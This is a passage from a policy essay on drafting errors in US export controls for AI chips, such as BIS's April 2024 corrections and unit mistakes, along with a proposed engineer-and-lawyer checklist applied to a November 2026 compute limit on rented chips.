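The April 2024 rule is unusually useful evidence because BIS listed its own mistakes in it. Some were errors in units. In one entry for chipmaking equipment, BIS had printed a pressure as 13.33 kilopascals instead of 13.33 pascals, making it a thousand times too high. The correct pressure is a fairly good vacuum, while the printed one is about an eighth of normal air pressure. Vacuum engineers often measure pressure in torr, and 13.33 pascals is 100 millitorr, so a drafter may have dropped the "milli" when converting the number.

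Other errors came from late changes to the draft. BIS had removed a fourth note to the entry for AI chips before publication, but the third note and ten other entries still referred to it. BIS had also mistakenly left 4A090.b empty, when it should have covered computers containing chips from the weaker class, 3A090.b. A lawyer could have found both problems by following every cross-reference, without knowing anything about chips.

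The most serious error took more thought to find. BIS had added paragraphs ending in ".z" to several existing entries, so that exporters could easily identify ordinary goods that contained an advanced AI chip. But it replaced the older controls on these goods with the AI chip controls, instead of applying both. Some powerful computers had previously needed a licence for every country except Canada. If a manufacturer put a controlled AI chip in one, the computer no longer needed a licence for many destinations, including close US allies. BIS acknowledged that this would "in essence implement a decontrol", and restored the older controls.

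No single paragraph was obviously wrong, so to find the error someone had to choose a product, add a chip to it and work out how its legal treatment changed. Engineers test software similarly, by changing one input and checking whether the result makes sense. BIS didn't say who found the error or whether a company had taken advantage of it. The faulty text was in force for about four and a half months.

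By several accounts, the rule did more than correct errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* (2024), described it as "revising and clarifying" the October rules. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* also found substantive changes in it. The association complained that some "clarifications" expanded the controls. The number of corrections is therefore only a rough measure of how many mistakes the drafters had made.

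### Asking BIS directly

An exporter that doesn't want to wait for the next rule can ask BIS to classify its product by submitting a classification request. The regulations give BIS 14 days to answer, though it can take longer. Companies seldom publish the replies, so the best-known example is an old one about software, from a similar procedure at the State Department. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked about a book on cryptography and a floppy disk containing source code printed in that book. The department decided that the book could be exported freely but the disk needed a licence as a munition. This gave Karn a clear legal answer, although any engineer would have said that the book and the disk contained the same program.

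A more recent example, involving an AI chip, is less clear. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had sought the Commerce Department's approval to sell China a slower chip designed to meet the limits. Officials told the company that the chip was still too powerful and needed a licence. It isn't publicly known whether AMD used the formal classification procedure. Either way, asking first did the company less harm than shipping the chip without the required licence would have.

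BIS issues advisory opinions on planned transactions and the meaning of rules. It publishes some of them, so other companies can use the answers too. One from September 2009 covered American parts in foreign products. A foreign-made product can fall under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, often 25 percent. Suppose a Japanese company puts an American sensor in a pump, and a German company puts the pump in a larger machine. Under the BIS opinion, the German company doesn't have to count the sensor again if the pump is a product in its own right.

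An opinion is less helpful when someone later applies it to a different question. According to the association's April 2024 comments, BIS cited the 2009 opinion while warning companies against restructuring their supply chains to avoid a licence requirement. The association replied that the opinion didn't discuss evasion, and that the law forbids evading a rule but generally allows companies to avoid it. After BIS's warning, a company's lawyer could no longer be sure that an engineer was allowed to openly replace an American sensor with a Japanese one.

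Published questions and answers are quicker and reach everyone at once. After the October 2022 rule restricted support for certain Chinese "semiconductor fabrication facilities", companies didn't know whether the term included plants that only package and test finished chips. BIS answered that it didn't, as long as that work left the chip's technology level unchanged. The association welcomed this but asked BIS to put the answer in the rule itself, so that exporters could rely on it with more confidence.

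The answers can also contain mistakes. On 29 December 2023 BIS wrote that some products with both encryption and an advanced AI chip had to meet the conditions of two licence exceptions. Under the list of controlled goods, however, one of those exceptions wasn't available for such products. The association was able to report the contradiction in its January comments only because BIS had moved the comment deadline from 18 December to 17 January, as announced in the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The April 2024 rule added the requirement to meet both sets of conditions to the regulations.

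All three procedures depend on someone realising that a term is ambiguous. If two exporters interpret a term differently and each is certain, neither will ask. BIS could reduce this risk by publishing its chip classifications with the confidential details removed, but nobody has tested whether companies would still submit requests if competitors could read the results.

### Work before the first draft

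BIS can get technical advice before publication from its technical advisory committees, which can discuss draft controls in closed sessions. The committees have found problems, including the clusters that undermined the supercomputer limits in 1999. They need enough time and an explanation of the purpose of a limit. The association asked BIS in 2023 to show members the reasons behind existing controls, because an engineer can't infer them from the numbers. But many members work for companies that sell the controlled products. If a member's employer makes a chip with a TPP of 5,000, a limit of 5,100 would be worth a lot of money to the employer. The member may also have no reason to mention a gap in the rule that the employer plans to use. BIS should therefore rely on the committees mainly for facts that others can check, such as how to count a chip's operations, and get separate advice on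 where to set the limit.

Workshops can bring in people with different interests, as the Defense Department's 1997 meeting on MTOPS did. Participants correctly identified the measure's weaknesses, but no one had to act on their findings by a particular date. BIS replaced the measure more than eight years later.

Joint papers have a similar limitation. *Building on the Basics* described the problem of clusters, but Congress still wrote MTOPS into law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) is a more recent example, with 19 authors including Lennart Heim, who trained as a computer engineer, and the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe. Writing a paper together forces people to agree on what their terms mean, at least in that paper. This probably helps, but there is no good evidence that rules based on joint papers contain fewer errors than others.

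A working demonstration is harder to misunderstand than a paper. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip by testing a prototype card that used the same design. The design attached a block of data to each message so that officials could recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze had a computer try random blocks until a false one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The government had adopted the design as a voluntary standard that February, so a test a few months earlier could have exposed the flaw before then.

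Brass and Aarne published their study of location checks for chips in 2024, a year before the Chip Security Act. The bill now accepts landmark servers, so its drafters apparently know of this kind of work. But the published tests are too small to give Congress an error rate it could write into law. A sensible next step would be to test several hundred chips, in data centres with good and bad connections, before anyone sets a numerical standard.

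Sometimes one person has both kinds of knowledge. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, worked as a physicist at the Fermilab particle laboratory and designed chips before he entered Congress. He could question Nvidia's representatives about feasibility without needing someone else to interpret their answers. His influence on the wording is harder to see, since the bill still doesn't specify how reliable a location check must be. One legislator's example also can't show that technical training produces better laws.

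### A checklist for drafters

The errors in these cases suggest six questions an engineer and a lawyer could answer together before publishing a technical limit. For each question, the table gives one past error and applies the question to the November 2026 limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP on rented chips.

| Question | Past error | November 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | Kilopascals instead of pascals | TPP, added over all the chips |
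| What is the number format? | No bit length in the 2023 executive order | Already part of TPP |
| Where does the device end? | No clear rule on whether a supercomputer can span two buildings | "Linked" data centres, with no minimum connection speed |
| Who measures? | Foundries had to judge a chip's speed from a file of shapes | The seller, with information from the data centre |
| When? | An attestation about a package that didn't exist yet | No period given |
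| What would a designer change to fall just below the limit? | Slower links on the A800 | A customer could rent from several operators |

The first question should also establish whether the limit is on a total (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP/s). The "Who measures" question should also cover how another person could check the answer, for example in a laboratory. The last question is best put to an engineer who has designed a product to meet such a limit, preferably one whose employer won't profit from the answer.

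The most obvious gap in the November 2026 limit is that it specifies no time period. A drafter could fill this gap by counting the highest aggregate TPP that the covered companies can use at any moment, with every shared chip counted in full. A company that uses 3,000 H100s for six hours a night would then be well above the limit. The data centre could calculate the highest aggregate TPP from its scheduling records. But the operator would also exceed the limit if its scheduler briefly assigned ten chips too many.

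To avoid that, the drafter might ignore any excess that lasts less than an hour. Asking the sixth question would show the drafter the flaw in this solution, which is that a customer could rent 1,500 H100s in 59-minute sessions with one-minute breaks between them, and use almost twice the permitted speed for 98 percent of the time.

Allowing ten hours of excess a month would stop this, but it would create a larger gap. A customer could use 100,000 H100s for those ten hours, or a million chip-hours, while the 757 chips that fit within the limit provide only about 545,000 in a 30-day month. The allowance therefore has to be measured in TPP-hours, so that a larger excess uses it up sooner. A lawyer working alone could easily have stopped at the ten-hour allowance, and an engineer might not have noticed that the original clause needed a time period.

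This checklist is an untested recommendation. It is based on known errors, so using it to find those errors again would prove very little. BIS could test it on future rules by giving the same draft to two small teams, each with an engineer and a lawyer, and giving the checklist to only one team. After several rules, BIS could compare how many of the errors that later needed correction each team had found and how much time each had spent on false alarms.
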